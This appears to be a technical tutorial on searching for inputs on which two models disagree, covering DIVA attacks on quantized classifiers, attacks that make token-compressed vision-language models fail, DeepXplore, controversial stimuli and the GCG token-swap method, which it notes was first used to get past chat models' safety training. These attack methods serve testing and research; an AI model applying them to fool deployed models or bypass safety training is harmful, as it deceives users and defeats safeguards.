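The attack on $g$ alone can still find a disagreement if its steps are small. With a step of 0.03 it first reaches $(0.01, 0.03)$, where $f$ is 0.025 and $g$ is −0.005. The models still disagree after the next step, but the step after that makes $f$ negative too. A search that tested the models only at the end would miss the disagreement, so the search should test them after every step.

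The result also depends on the weight $c$. The gradient of $f - c\,g$ is $(1 - c,\; 0.5 + 0.5c)$. With $c = 2$ its signs are $(-1, +1)$, so the search makes the same move as the attack on $g$ alone. With $c = 0.5$ both signs are positive, so the step leads to $(0.14, 0.1)$ and both models stay correct. An image has many thousands of pixels, and their gradient signs flip at different values of $c$, so changing $c$ has a more gradual effect.

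### DIVA

Hao and colleagues published this procedure in 2022 as DIVA, short for differential evasive attack. Like DeepXplore, it builds on differential testing, but it is designed to make only the modified copy fail. They tested it on three standard classifiers, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They quantized a copy of each classifier to 8-bit integers, then briefly trained the copy with the rounding in place so its weights could adjust.

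Rounding makes step 3 difficult because a rounded number, like a label, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Hao and colleagues therefore took their gradients from the training version of the copy, which rounds on the forward pass but ignores the rounding on the backward pass.

The seeds were 3,000 images that all the models classified correctly. Each search started from the unaltered image, took at most 20 steps of 1/255, and kept the change within 8/255. For comparison, Hao and colleagues ran PGD with the same settings on the quantized copy alone.

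| Result across the three architectures | PGD on the copy alone | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Copy wrong, whatever the original does | 98.4–98.7% | 95.1–97.0% |
| Copy wrong and original still right | 30.2–50.9% | 92.3–97% |
| Average gap between the two models' confidence in the correct class | 18.6–25 points | 56.6–72.4 points |

PGD fooled the copy slightly more often than DIVA did, but it often fooled the original too. On ResNet50, PGD's rate of fooling only the copy levelled off at 40.8% by step 7, while DIVA's reached 96.9% by step 11. The original and the copy disagreed on only 8.1% of ordinary test images, but DIVA found a disagreement close to almost every image on which they agreed.

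DIVA ran at about one second per step on a server with eight GPUs, almost the same speed as PGD.

Hao and colleagues tried values of the weight $c$ from 0 to 10. The best value was 10 for one architecture, 1 for another and 0.1 for the third, with peak success between 94.4% and 97.7%. Success stayed fairly high from 0.001 to 1, a surprisingly wide range given the two-dimensional example.

The softmax function probably explains this tolerance. Its slope, $p_y(1-p_y)$, is tiny when a model is confident, so the balance between the two terms shifts as the models' confidence changes, whatever the starting value of $c$. For a photograph in one of the paper's examples, the original gave "pineapple" a probability of 100.0% and the copy gave it 98.5%. The slope is then almost zero for the original and about 0.015 for the copy, so the first steps are aimed almost entirely at the copy, as in PGD. As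 the original's confidence falls, its slope grows and its term begins to counteract the fall. At the end of that search, the copy gave "cairn" (a pile of stones) a probability of 79.2%, while the original still gave "pineapple" 76.1%.

DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8% of images against pruned copies, including some that were also quantized. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's than before. Pruning had changed the models more, and the pruned copies already disagreed with their originals on 17.1 to 33.5% of unaltered images, so an attack on the copy was less likely to fool the original too.

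Hao and colleagues also attacked a face recognition model that distinguishes 150 people. The original was 99.4% accurate, and its quantized copy, running on a phone-type processor, was 99.0% accurate. On 98% of the test images, DIVA made the copy fail while the original stayed correct. With an additional loss term that rewarded a chosen wrong identity, the search could get a face misidentified as an average of 8.3 other people.

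An attacker may be able to extract the copy from a phone but have no access to the original. For this case, Hao and colleagues trained a full-precision surrogate for the original to imitate the copy, using 12,811 images that were not in the original's training data. They then ran DIVA on the surrogate and the copy. Between 71.1 and 96.2% of the resulting images fooled the copy but not the true original. With surrogates for both models, the success rate fell to between 30.3 and 77.2%. The attack works with surrogates because inputs optimized on one model often affect similar models too.

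**Adversarially trained models.** Adversarial training feeds a network PGD-altered images during training so that it learns to classify them correctly. On an adversarially trained ResNet50 and its quantized copy, PGD produced one-sided failures on only 10.5% of images, and DIVA with $c = 5$ on 12.8%. Lowering $c$ to 1.5 worked better. Hao and colleagues suggest that little space remains between the two models' decision boundaries because training has pushed both models to cover the worst cases.

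The copy classified only 22.6% of images correctly under PGD and 21.8% under DIVA, so the low rate does not mean that it withstood the attacks. A one-sided success rate leaves out images on which both models fail, so it can be low either because both models are robust or because they often fail together.

### Models that discard part of the image

In 2026 several groups applied the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models turn an image into a series of tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model). To save computation, many systems keep only the tokens that seem most important, or merge similar ones, before the language part of the model processes them. The reference model is then the model run on all the tokens, and the target model is the same model, with the same weights, run on the reduced set.

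Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, state an objective much like DIVA's. In the notation used here, it is

$$\max_x \; D\big(g(x), f(x_0)\big) - \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(x_0)\big)$$

The search compares the answers from both runs with the full run's answer on the seed image. It aims to move the compressed run's answer away from that original answer while keeping the full run's answer close to it, so it doesn't need a correct label.

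The gradient cannot pass through the compression step, because the model either keeps a token or drops it. Zhang and colleagues instead optimize the importance scores that decide which tokens to keep, since these scores change smoothly. They alter only the least important parts of the image, using a loss that raises those parts' scores above the scores of the important ones. The compressed run then keeps the wrong tokens. The full run still has every token, including those from the important parts of the image, which are unaltered.

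They measured the effect by subtracting the share of normal performance that survived the attack in the compressed run from the share that survived in the full run. The average gap was 47.61 points, compared with 2.36 for an ordinary attack and random noise. But the figure depends heavily on the setting. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused one altered image per question across four compression methods and several token budgets. On LLaVA, they found that Zhang and colleagues' attack caused failures specific to compression in only 3.24% of cases.

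Li and colleagues' own attack, CIRA, reached 20.35% in the same test, and the full run failed on 6.92% of the images it had originally answered correctly. CIRA needs gradients only from the image encoder. One loss term reverses the tokens' importance ranking, while the other preserves the content of important tokens that fall in the ranking so that the full run can still use them.

The attack counts as successful only if both runs answer correctly before it and, afterwards, the full run is still right but the compressed run is wrong. This test is a useful model for other searches because it excludes errors that compression had already caused and errors that the attack causes in both runs.

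In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the two terms of a similar loss separately. One term lowers the image encoder's attention to 64 important tokens, and the other preserves the content of those tokens. The bound was 2/255, and each search ran for 100 steps.

| Loss | Full run's accuracy, as a share of normal | Compressed run wrong, where the full run stayed right |
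|---|---|---|
| Lower the attention only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| Preserve the content only | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 96.3% | 22.1% |

Without the attention term (middle row), the compressed run still failed on 14.5% of the images that counted, although nothing in the preservation term pushes the two runs apart. The search started from random noise within the bound, and the preservation term protected only 64 of the 576 tokens, so the remaining noise may have been enough to make the compressed run fail. Adding the attention term (last row) raised the rate by only about 8 points, and in some of the 16 combinations of dataset and compression method it lowered the rate.

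The results were stronger on newer models. On Qwen3.5-9B, a version of the attack with access to the whole model and the correct answers retained 99.3% of the full run's accuracy while making the compressed run fail on 46.43% of the images that counted.

### How runs fail

The log of a search should record both models' scores, their predicted labels, and the size of each loss term's gradient at every step, because these can help explain why a search ended without a disagreement. The labels alone don't show whether the models were getting closer to disagreeing. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) measures how quantization shifts the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" in vision-language models, and this gap can move a long way before the answer changes.

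**The gradient vanishes at the start.** The loss is flat from the first step, and the gradient entries are zero or close to it. Overconfidence is a common cause. In one example from *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), the classifiers VGG19 and DenseNet-161 had a confidence of 1.00 in full precision and after quantization to 8 and 4 bits, so a loss built on probabilities would have almost no gradient. A loss built on logits avoids this problem. KL and L1 also give no direction where the two models agree exactly. In that case, a small random change to the seed or a few steps against the target alone can start the search.

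Quantization can also hide a usable gradient, an effect known as gradient masking. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) argues that this is why quantized image models appear to resist attacks, and notes that attacks can be designed to overcome it. To get around the masking, a search can ignore the rounding on the backward pass, as Hao and colleagues did, or take gradients from a full-precision surrogate.

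**The search oscillates.** The loss rises and falls without a trend, and many gradient entries change sign at every step, because the image is jumping back and forth across a region narrower than the step. Halving the step size usually helps, as does keeping the best image found so far instead of the last one. Another standard remedy is momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. However, it did not improve PGD's one-sided success rate in Hao and colleagues' tests (39.4% with momentum and 40.6% without).

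The exact step size may matter little when the search has many steps. Yan and colleagues varied the step size from 0.25/255 to 1.75/255, and the compressed run's average accuracy stayed between 84.1% and 85.5%.

**Both models' answers change.** The target model's answer becomes wrong, but the reference model's confidence also falls, and soon its answer changes too. This happened in most of the PGD runs on quantized copies. The remedy is to give the reference model more weight. In Li and colleagues' tests on one compression method, removing the preservation term raised the full run's failures from 6.92% to 23.10%, while failures specific to compression hardly changed (18.22% with the term and 17.04% without). Increasing the term's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 on one dataset cut the full run's failures from 9.57% to 4.61% and lowered compression-specific failures by only about one point.

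A loss built on probabilities makes this failure hard to reverse. Once the reference model is confidently wrong, $p_y$ and its slope with respect to the correct class's logit are both close to zero, so the term meant to restore the correct answer has almost no effect. Using $\log p_y$ for the reference model solves this, because its slope is $1 - p_y$, which is then close to 1. A simpler option is to return to the last image that the reference model classified correctly and continue with smaller steps.

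**One loss term dominates.** One term improves steadily while the other stalls or gets worse, and their logged gradients differ greatly in size. The first two rows of Yan and colleagues' results show the extremes. Adjusting the weight by hand works with two terms but becomes awkward with more. Yan and colleagues' version for another model, InternVL3.5, has seven terms with weights from 0.05 to 60.

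For Qwen3.5 they instead scaled each term's gradient to length 1 before applying its weight:

$$d = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{\nabla_x L_k}{\lVert \nabla_x L_k \rVert_2}$$

The search then moves each pixel according to the sign of $d$. A term with a large gradient can no longer dominate the others, and the weights $w_k$ directly set how much each term counts. But scaling also enlarges a gradient that is tiny because its term has nothing left to improve. Yan and colleagues did not test the scaling separately, so the good results on Qwen3.5 may be due more to this version's greater access.

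If none of these remedies produces a disagreement, a verification program can sometimes establish whether one exists. Amir and colleagues join the two networks into one of roughly twice the size and use the verifier to check whether any permitted input gives a divergence above a chosen value. They repeat the check with new values, each time halving the range that could contain the largest divergence. A negative result proves that no permitted input gives a divergence above the chosen value, but such proofs are practical only for small networks.

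## Choosing where the search starts and what it may change

A divergence search can only find disagreements within its permitted set of inputs, and it often stops at the first disagreement it reaches from its seed input. The seed and the permitted set therefore determine what kinds of differences between two models the search can find.

Most published searches use one of three set-ups. The first makes a small change to a natural input, as DIVA does with its bound of 8/255 per pixel. The search may change every colour value in the image, but each value is limited to 17 levels. It can find places very close to an ordinary photograph where the two models' decision boundaries differ. Such a difference matters mainly when somebody might tamper with the input, because a pattern tailored to expose it is unlikely to arise by chance.

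A search can instead be limited to changes that occur in the world, such as dimmer light or a partly covered lens. These changes may be large and plainly visible. A disagreement found this way could happen to a user without any attacker. If only the overall brightness may vary, the search has a single number to adjust.

The least restricted search starts from random noise and can set every pixel to any value. The resulting images can look unlike any photograph, so they provide little information about failures in normal use. They do show which patterns are enough to make each model predict a class, which ordinary test images may never reveal.

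### DeepXplore and realistic changes

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to search several networks at once. It takes a seed that all of them assign to the same class $c$, picks one network $j$ at random, and climbs the gradient of

$$\sum_{k \neq j} p_k(c) \;-\; \lambda_1\, p_j(c) \;+\; \lambda_2\, h_n(x)$$

Here $p_k(c)$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$. The first term keeps the other networks on their original prediction, and the second pushes network $j$ away from it. With two networks and no third term, the objective is the difference between the two networks' probabilities for one class, which DIVA later used.

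The third term is meant to make the search find more varied inputs. $h_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron $n$ that no earlier test input has activated, and the search tries to raise it above a threshold. The share of neurons that at least one test input has activated is called neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks, because almost any input runs all the code. In every network Pei and colleagues tested, ten random inputs ran all the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons.

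DeepXplore enforces its realistic changes by editing the gradient before each step:

- For lighting, it takes the mean of all the gradient entries and moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to that mean.
- For an obstacle in front of the lens, it keeps the gradient inside one rectangle, which it may place anywhere, and ignores the rest.
- For dirt on the lens, it picks several tiny squares and sets the gradient to zero in any square where the mean is positive, so the squares can only get darker.
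- For Android apps, which the classifiers see as lists of yes-or-no features, it may only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It never removes an entry or touches the code, so the app should still work.

Such rules make the objective increase more slowly. Suppose an image has four pixels with gradient entries of 3, −1, −1 and 0. PGD would raise the first pixel and lower the next two, which increases the objective by about 5 times the step size. The lighting rule raises all four pixels because the mean gradient, 0.25, is positive, and the objective increases by only about the step size.

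Even so, DeepXplore found many disagreements. Pei and colleagues ran it on three networks for each of five kinds of data, with 2,000 random seeds per run.

| Data | Permitted change | Disagreements found, by network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Overall brightness | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | Overall brightness | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Road images for steering | Overall brightness | 1,720 to 1,930 |
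| Features of PDF files | Separate rules for each feature | 789 to 1,253 |
| Features of Android apps | Additions to the manifest | 2,000 for each network |

In one case, a steering network correctly turned left when given a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

The ImageNet result is less alarming than it looks, because the lighting rule restricts only the kind of change. Pei and colleagues describe no limit on its total size beyond the valid range of pixel values. A search that can brighten a photograph until it is almost white will eventually reach images on which disagreement is unsurprising. To be realistic, the change also needs a bound, such as the range of exposures the camera can produce. A gradient is hardly necessary when the search varies only one number, since 256 brightness levels allow only 510 possible shifts and one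 could try them all.

### What neuron coverage bought

To test the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the search on digits three times with it ($\lambda_2 = 1$) and three times without it ($\lambda_2 = 0$).

| Run | Finds without the term | Finds with the term | Diversity without | Diversity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

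The term raised diversity by 7 to 30% and cut the number of finds by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade-off, because many finds may have the same cause. Neuron coverage rose by only a little over one percentage point.

However, their measure of diversity is weak. It averages the L1 distance between each found image and its seed, so it does not compare the found images with each other. Ten images that had all moved far in the same direction would score as very diverse. In this experiment the search could change only the brightness, so a greater distance mostly means that it brightened or darkened the image more.

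There is better evidence that coverage depends on what an image shows. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared on average 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared 46. But the experiment did not test whether this overlap also distinguishes one cause of error from another, and it may not.

### How small a difference the search can expose

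Pei and colleagues also measured how similar two networks can be before the search fails. They trained a small digit classifier, LeNet-1, on 60,000 images for ten epochs (passes through the data). Then they made variants of it and counted the steps the search took to find the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds.

| Difference from the original | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
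| 1 training image | None within 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 1,000 training images | 504 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 5 training epochs | 454 |
| 40 training epochs | 210 |
| 1 extra neuron per layer | 70 |
| 4 extra neurons per layer | 19 |

A difference of one extra neuron per layer was far easier to expose than a difference of 10,000 training images. But the comparison is not quite even. LeNet-1 has only 52 neurons by the paper's count, so adding one per layer is a sizeable change. (The added neurons are filters, each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in the image.) A network with a different shape must also start training with at least some different random weights, and that alone may produce disagreements. Separating the two effects would require a control pair with the same shape but different starting weights.

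A failed search from a single training image does not prove that the two networks agree on every image the lighting rule allows.

Changes to the training data are easier to trace when they are systematic. In the test with mislabelled nines, Pei and colleagues searched for images that the clean network classified as 9 and its corrupted twin classified as 1. They then found the training images most similar to each one, using a measure that compares local structure instead of single pixels, and flagged these as corrupted. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. They do not report how many correctly labelled images they flagged by mistake, and they knew in advance which two digits to compare. An auditor without that knowledge would have to search all 90 ordered pairs of digits, and would also need a clean twin.

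The inputs the search finds can also serve as training data. When Pei and colleagues added 100 of them to the training set, labelled by majority vote, accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images.

### From maximum differentiation to controversial stimuli

Before deep learning took off, vision scientists were already making images on which models disagree, to learn which model best predicts human perception. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares models that each predict a single quantity, such as the perceived quality of an image. The method makes two versions of an image, one that maximizes the first model's response and one that minimizes it, while holding the second model's response fixed. It then swaps the models' roles and repeats.

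To first order, one can hold $g$ fixed while raising $f$ by removing from $f$'s gradient the part that points along $g$'s:

$$d = \nabla_x f - \frac{\nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x g}{\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert^2}\, \nabla_x g$$

In the two-dimensional worked example above, the gradients of $f$ and $g$ are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$, so $d = (0.4, 0.8)$. Moving the input by $td$ raises $f$ by $0.8t$ and leaves $g$ unchanged.

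People then look at the pairs. If one model rates two images as very different, the other rates them as equal, and people can easily tell them apart, the first model has done better. In Wang and Simoncelli's method, the model whose extreme pairs are easier to tell apart wins.

Later work extended the method to more models and other tasks. In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues adapted it to choosing among models when people can judge only a few samples. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applied it to ImageNet classifiers by selecting images instead of synthesizing them, and found differences that the classifiers' similar accuracy scores had not shown. The paper also points out that the competition only ranks models against each other and assumes they are all reasonably good.

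Golan and colleagues generate controversial stimuli by driving both models towards different answers, instead of changing one model's output while holding the other's fixed, as MAD does. Their method also handles outputs with many classes, and it can search the whole space of images instead of only those near a photograph.

Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers, which make 36 pairs. Most were discriminative, meaning that they learn only to map an image to a label. Others were generative. They model what images of each digit look like and choose the digit whose model best fits the image. The most elaborate generative classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate network for each digit.

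Every search started from uniform random noise and maximized the smooth version of the minimum score described earlier. It ran in three rounds, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 10 and then 100 to bring the smooth score closer to the true minimum. If the final score was below 0.85, the search restarted from new noise, up to five times.

ABS runs an optimization each time it classifies an image, so there is no formula for its gradient. Golan and colleagues estimated the gradient for all nine models by nudging each of the 784 pixels up and down, at first by the full brightness range and eventually by 1/256 of it. This takes 1,568 evaluations per step, but with the large early nudges, the search unexpectedly got stuck on poor images less often than it did with exact gradients. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, searches with exact gradients rarely got stuck.

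For each pair of models, Golan and colleagues chose 20 images from up to 90, maximizing the total score while requiring each digit to be the target exactly twice for each model. The 30 participants viewed the resulting 720 images and 100 ordinary test images, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image. The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with each model's probabilities.

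### Why generative models predicted people better

ABS predicted the ratings best. A much simpler generative model came next, followed by a classifier that scores each digit by how well it can reconstruct the image, and one of the adversarially trained classifiers. The other discriminative models did significantly worse.

The images suggest why. Suppose the search is for an image that ABS classifies as a 7 and a discriminative classifier classifies as a 3. ABS gives 7 a high score only if its model of sevens can account for the image, so the image has to contain something shaped like a 7. The discriminative classifier has learned only what separates threes from other digits, so scattered marks that mean nothing to a person can be enough to make it answer 3. The resulting image looks like a 7 to people, so their judgments agree with ABS. When both networks were discriminative classifiers,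 neither required anything shaped like a digit, and the search mostly produced images that people could not read.

Golan and colleagues checked several other explanations. A discriminative classifier trained on images without digits still classified meaningless patterns as digits. Giving it a separate network for each digit, as ABS has, did not help either. ABS also kept its advantage when the searches began from test images instead of noise, so the result did not depend on the starting point.

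The evidence for generative models is weaker outside this experiment. On the 100 ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than ABS and the simpler generative model did. On CIFAR-10, where ABS does not work well, a hybrid of the two approaches best predicted the ratings of 60 people over all images. But on the 420 controversial images of each replication, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained classifiers, and the simple generative model came last. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

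In a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the researchers, argues that the visual system combines quick discriminative recognition with generative computations. Digits and thumbnail photographs are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion.

### Searching inside an image generator

When an image means nothing to people, their answers cannot show which model is closer to human vision, only that both are far from it. Newer studies avoid this by letting the search vary the input $w$ of an image generator $G$ instead of the pixels:

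$$\max_{w} \; D\big(f(G(w)),\, g(G(w))\big)$$

The permitted set is then all the images the generator can produce. If the generator is differentiable, backpropagation carries the gradient from the pixels back to $w$.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, did this with a three-dimensional face model controlled by 398 numbers. They compared how well six networks, with the same architecture but trained on different tasks, predicted which faces people find similar. They also trained a second copy of each network. For each network, their objective measures how well it predicts its own copy and subtracts how well the best of the other five predicts that copy. A set of faces scores highly only if the copies agree and the different networks disagree, so quirks of a single training run do not count.

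Thirty people judged randomly drawn faces, and another thirty judged faces chosen to cover a wide range of similarity. No network clearly predicted the judgements best on either set. Thirty more people judged the optimized faces, and one network predicted their judgements significantly better than the other five did. It had learned to recover the face model's settings from a picture, a task known as inverse rendering. A second set, optimized from a different random start, gave the same result. The inverse-rendering network had an advantage, because the same face model had produced both its training images and the test faces.

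A follow-up study shows that the generator that defines the permitted set can change which model comes out ahead. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six types of network with 864 participants and 12 independently generated sets of faces per condition. On frontal faces from the original face model, random pairs did not separate any two networks, but optimized pairs separated two weak networks from the other four, which included the inverse-rendering network. On photorealistic faces from another generator, a network trained to identify people in real photographs beat all five others, even with random faces.

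Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) extended the method to large photographic classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched inside BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, by varying 130 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, and two classifiers scored each image. Because this search uses no gradients, it also works where quantization or a defence hides them.

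The study produced 1,008 images using four adversarially trained classifiers and eight classes. Ten people viewed each image and chose between the two classes the classifiers had given it. Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3% of the images made to target it, while the majority choice of the other viewers matched a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

Each image targets two classifiers that give opposite answers, and a person can agree with only one of them, so the figures near 50% had to average 50% across the four classifiers. One classifier could still have done well at the expense of the others, but none did. The figures for untargeted classifiers are more informative because their average isn't fixed. On images made for other pairs, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers averaged 67.3%, whereas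 two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether generative classifiers would do better on photographs of this kind.

Choosing stimuli to distinguish between competing models has an older basis in statistics. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) describes a recent review that connects controversial stimuli with Bayesian optimal experimental design, which picks the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty between theories.

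### Seeds, restarts and repeated causes

The number of seeds needed depends on the purpose of the search. One seed may be enough to prove that two models differ. Estimating how often the search succeeds requires a random sample of seeds, spread over the classes. If the true rate is near 50%, 100 seeds give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and 2,000 seeds give about 2. If 100 random seeds produce no disagreement, the search's success rate on such inputs is probably below 3%.

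Restarts help when the search gets stuck. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time. Reznik and colleagues ran eight searches for every combination of models and classes and kept the best three images. Eight searches were enough for 991 of the 1,008 images, and the other 17 took extra runs. Keeping the best of several attempts also makes disagreements look larger, so a control pair should get the same number of restarts.

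When the goal is variety, trying a new seed is usually better than restarting again from an old one. Restarts are more useful when the search has to find a particular disagreement, such as an image that one model classifies as a lion and the other as a race car.

Generating a whole set of inputs again from new random starts tests whether a conclusion depends on one lucky set. Guo and colleagues did this with 12 sets per condition.

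The raw number of finds is a poor measure of how many ways two models differ. As Pei and colleagues note, anyone can turn one find into many by altering it slightly. In their test with mislabelled nines, every image that the clean network called 9 and the other called 1 could go back to the same corrupted labels, however many the search found. Several habits reduce this kind of double counting:

- Keep at most one find per seed.
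- Report finds by pair of answers, such as "9 against 1", as well as in total. If one pair dominates, limit its share, as Golan and colleagues did when they used each digit equally often.
- Measure distances between the finds themselves, not only from each find to its seed.
- Take the change that worked on one seed and apply it to others. If the same change separates the models on most of them, count it as one cause.
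- When a likely cause can be repaired, repair it and run the old finds again. Those that no longer separate the models probably shared that cause.
- Train a second copy of each model where the budget allows, and set aside disagreements that do not recur with the copies, since these may come from the random seed of one training run.

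## Searching over tokens in language models

The small gradient steps that work on images cannot be applied directly to text, because a search can only replace a token with another from a fixed vocabulary.

A language model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector of continuous numbers per token, and computes everything else from those vectors. PGD could adjust the vectors directly, but it might end 60% of the way from the vector for "cat" to the vector for "dog". No token has that vector, so nobody could type the result, and rounding it to the nearest token can undo the search's progress.

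*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient only to suggest token swaps, then tests them by running the model. GCG was first used to get past the safety training of chat models, but it works with any loss that has a gradient. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) used a version of it to find text that makes models answer in German. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) used GCG to look for a prompt that matches a given picture.

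### One gradient entry for every possible swap

A one-hot vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. *ADAPT* (2026) explains why this helps. Multiplying the one-hot vector $e_i$ at position $i$ by the embedding matrix $W$ gives the same vector as looking up the token, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not. Backpropagation can therefore continue past the embedding $h_i$ to the one-hot vector itself:

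$$G_i = \nabla_{e_i} L = W\,\nabla_{h_i} L$$

$G_i$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ lowers entry $a$ of the one-hot vector by 1 and raises entry $b$ by 1, so to first order the loss changes by

$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx G_{i,b} - G_{i,a}$$

A single backward pass produces these estimates for every swap at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 640,000 estimates.

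Each step of GCG then runs as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current prompt to get $G_i$ at every position that the search may change.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries. The current token's entry is the same for every swap at that position, so it does not affect the order.
3. Make $B$ candidate prompts. For each one, pick a position at random and a token at random from its list, and change nothing else.
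4. Run the model forwards on all $B$ candidates and compute their exact losses.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

Zou and colleagues changed 20 tokens over 500 steps, with $k = 256$ and $B = 512$. With these settings, the lists contain 5,120 swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. The best candidate in a batch can be worse than the current prompt, so the loss sometimes rises. The search should therefore save the best prompt it has seen. The variant in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss.

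An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same, but it picks one position per step and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tested the same number of candidates per step but spread them over all positions. In tests that required a model to reproduce a given text exactly, this raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open chat models.

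### Where the estimate goes wrong

The gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the input, but a swap replaces a whole token, so the actual loss can be far from the gradient's linear estimate. Each entry of $G_i$ is the dot product of a token's embedding with the gradient at that position, so a token whose embedding has an unusually large norm can get an extreme score, even though the linear estimate is least reliable over long distances.

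Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, point out that $k = 1$ would be enough if the gradient were accurate. The search needs hundreds of exact evaluations per step because the gradient is inaccurate. They also found that one source of the inaccuracy is a conflict between two parts of the gradient. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the gradient returns to the input both through the layers' own computations and directly along the total. In most layers these two parts partly opposed each other. Halving the part that came through the layers raised the rate of exact matches on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 72%, whereas reducing the other part lowered it to zero.

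A search over single tokens doesn't need the gradient, because it can try every token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which rate a chatbot's answer with one number. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-token answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. Even the smaller vocabulary allows over 16 billion two-token answers, so the researchers used GCG to search for longer answers.

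### Searching two models at once

To search a pair, the loss has to depend on both models. With paired targets it is the target model's loss on one text plus $\lambda$ times the reference model's loss on another. If both models use the same vocabulary, their gradients have the same length and the search can add them:

$$G_i = G_i^{\,g} + \lambda\, G_i^{\,f}$$

The top-$k$ lists come from this sum. The search then scores every candidate on both models and keeps the one with the lowest combined loss. A prompt counts as a success only if the two models' actual answers differ in the intended way. Wang and colleagues use this form to compare one model at two numerical precisions.

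| Part of one step | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |
| Scoring $B$ candidates | $B$ forward passes | $2B$ forward passes |
| Total for $B = 512$ | 513 forward, 1 backward | 1,026 forward, 2 backward |

A run of 500 steps on two models thus takes 513,000 forward passes, though a GPU can process many candidates together. *GPT, But Backwards* reports a similar number for one model, 490,700 passes, with 700 steps and 700 candidates per step. Generating answers for the success test takes extra passes for each new token, so it makes sense to test only the prompt that the search keeps. Averaging the loss over several sampled answers multiplies the number of scoring passes, so two models would need 102,400 passes per step with 100 answers.

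When the gradients are added, a much larger one can dominate the sum. Zou and colleagues, who searched for one prompt that worked on several models, prevented this by limiting each gradient to length 1 before adding them. This is less suitable when the objective is a general divergence between two nearly identical models, because the useful signal is then the small difference between two large gradients, and rescaling each gradient separately prevents their shared part from cancelling.

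Chen and colleagues take the gradient only from the model that should give the chosen letter, and use the second model only to score candidates. The second model therefore doesn't have to provide gradients, though this saves just one backward pass per step. The method suits their case because the second model is unrelated to the first. If the models were nearly identical, most of the suggested swaps would change both models' outputs in the same way, and exact scoring would have few useful candidates to choose from.

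### One step with invented numbers

Suppose a prompt asks "Is a tomato a vegetable?" and ends with two tokens that the search can change. Both tokens start as exclamation marks, and each model can answer only "yes" or "no". With $\lambda = 1$, the search looks for an ending that makes the reference model answer "yes" and the target model answer "no".

At the start, both models give "yes" a probability of 0.60, so the target gives "no" 0.40. The loss is $-\log 0.60 - \log 0.40 = 0.51 + 0.92 = 1.43$. With $k = 2$, the lists contain four swaps, and the search tests them all.

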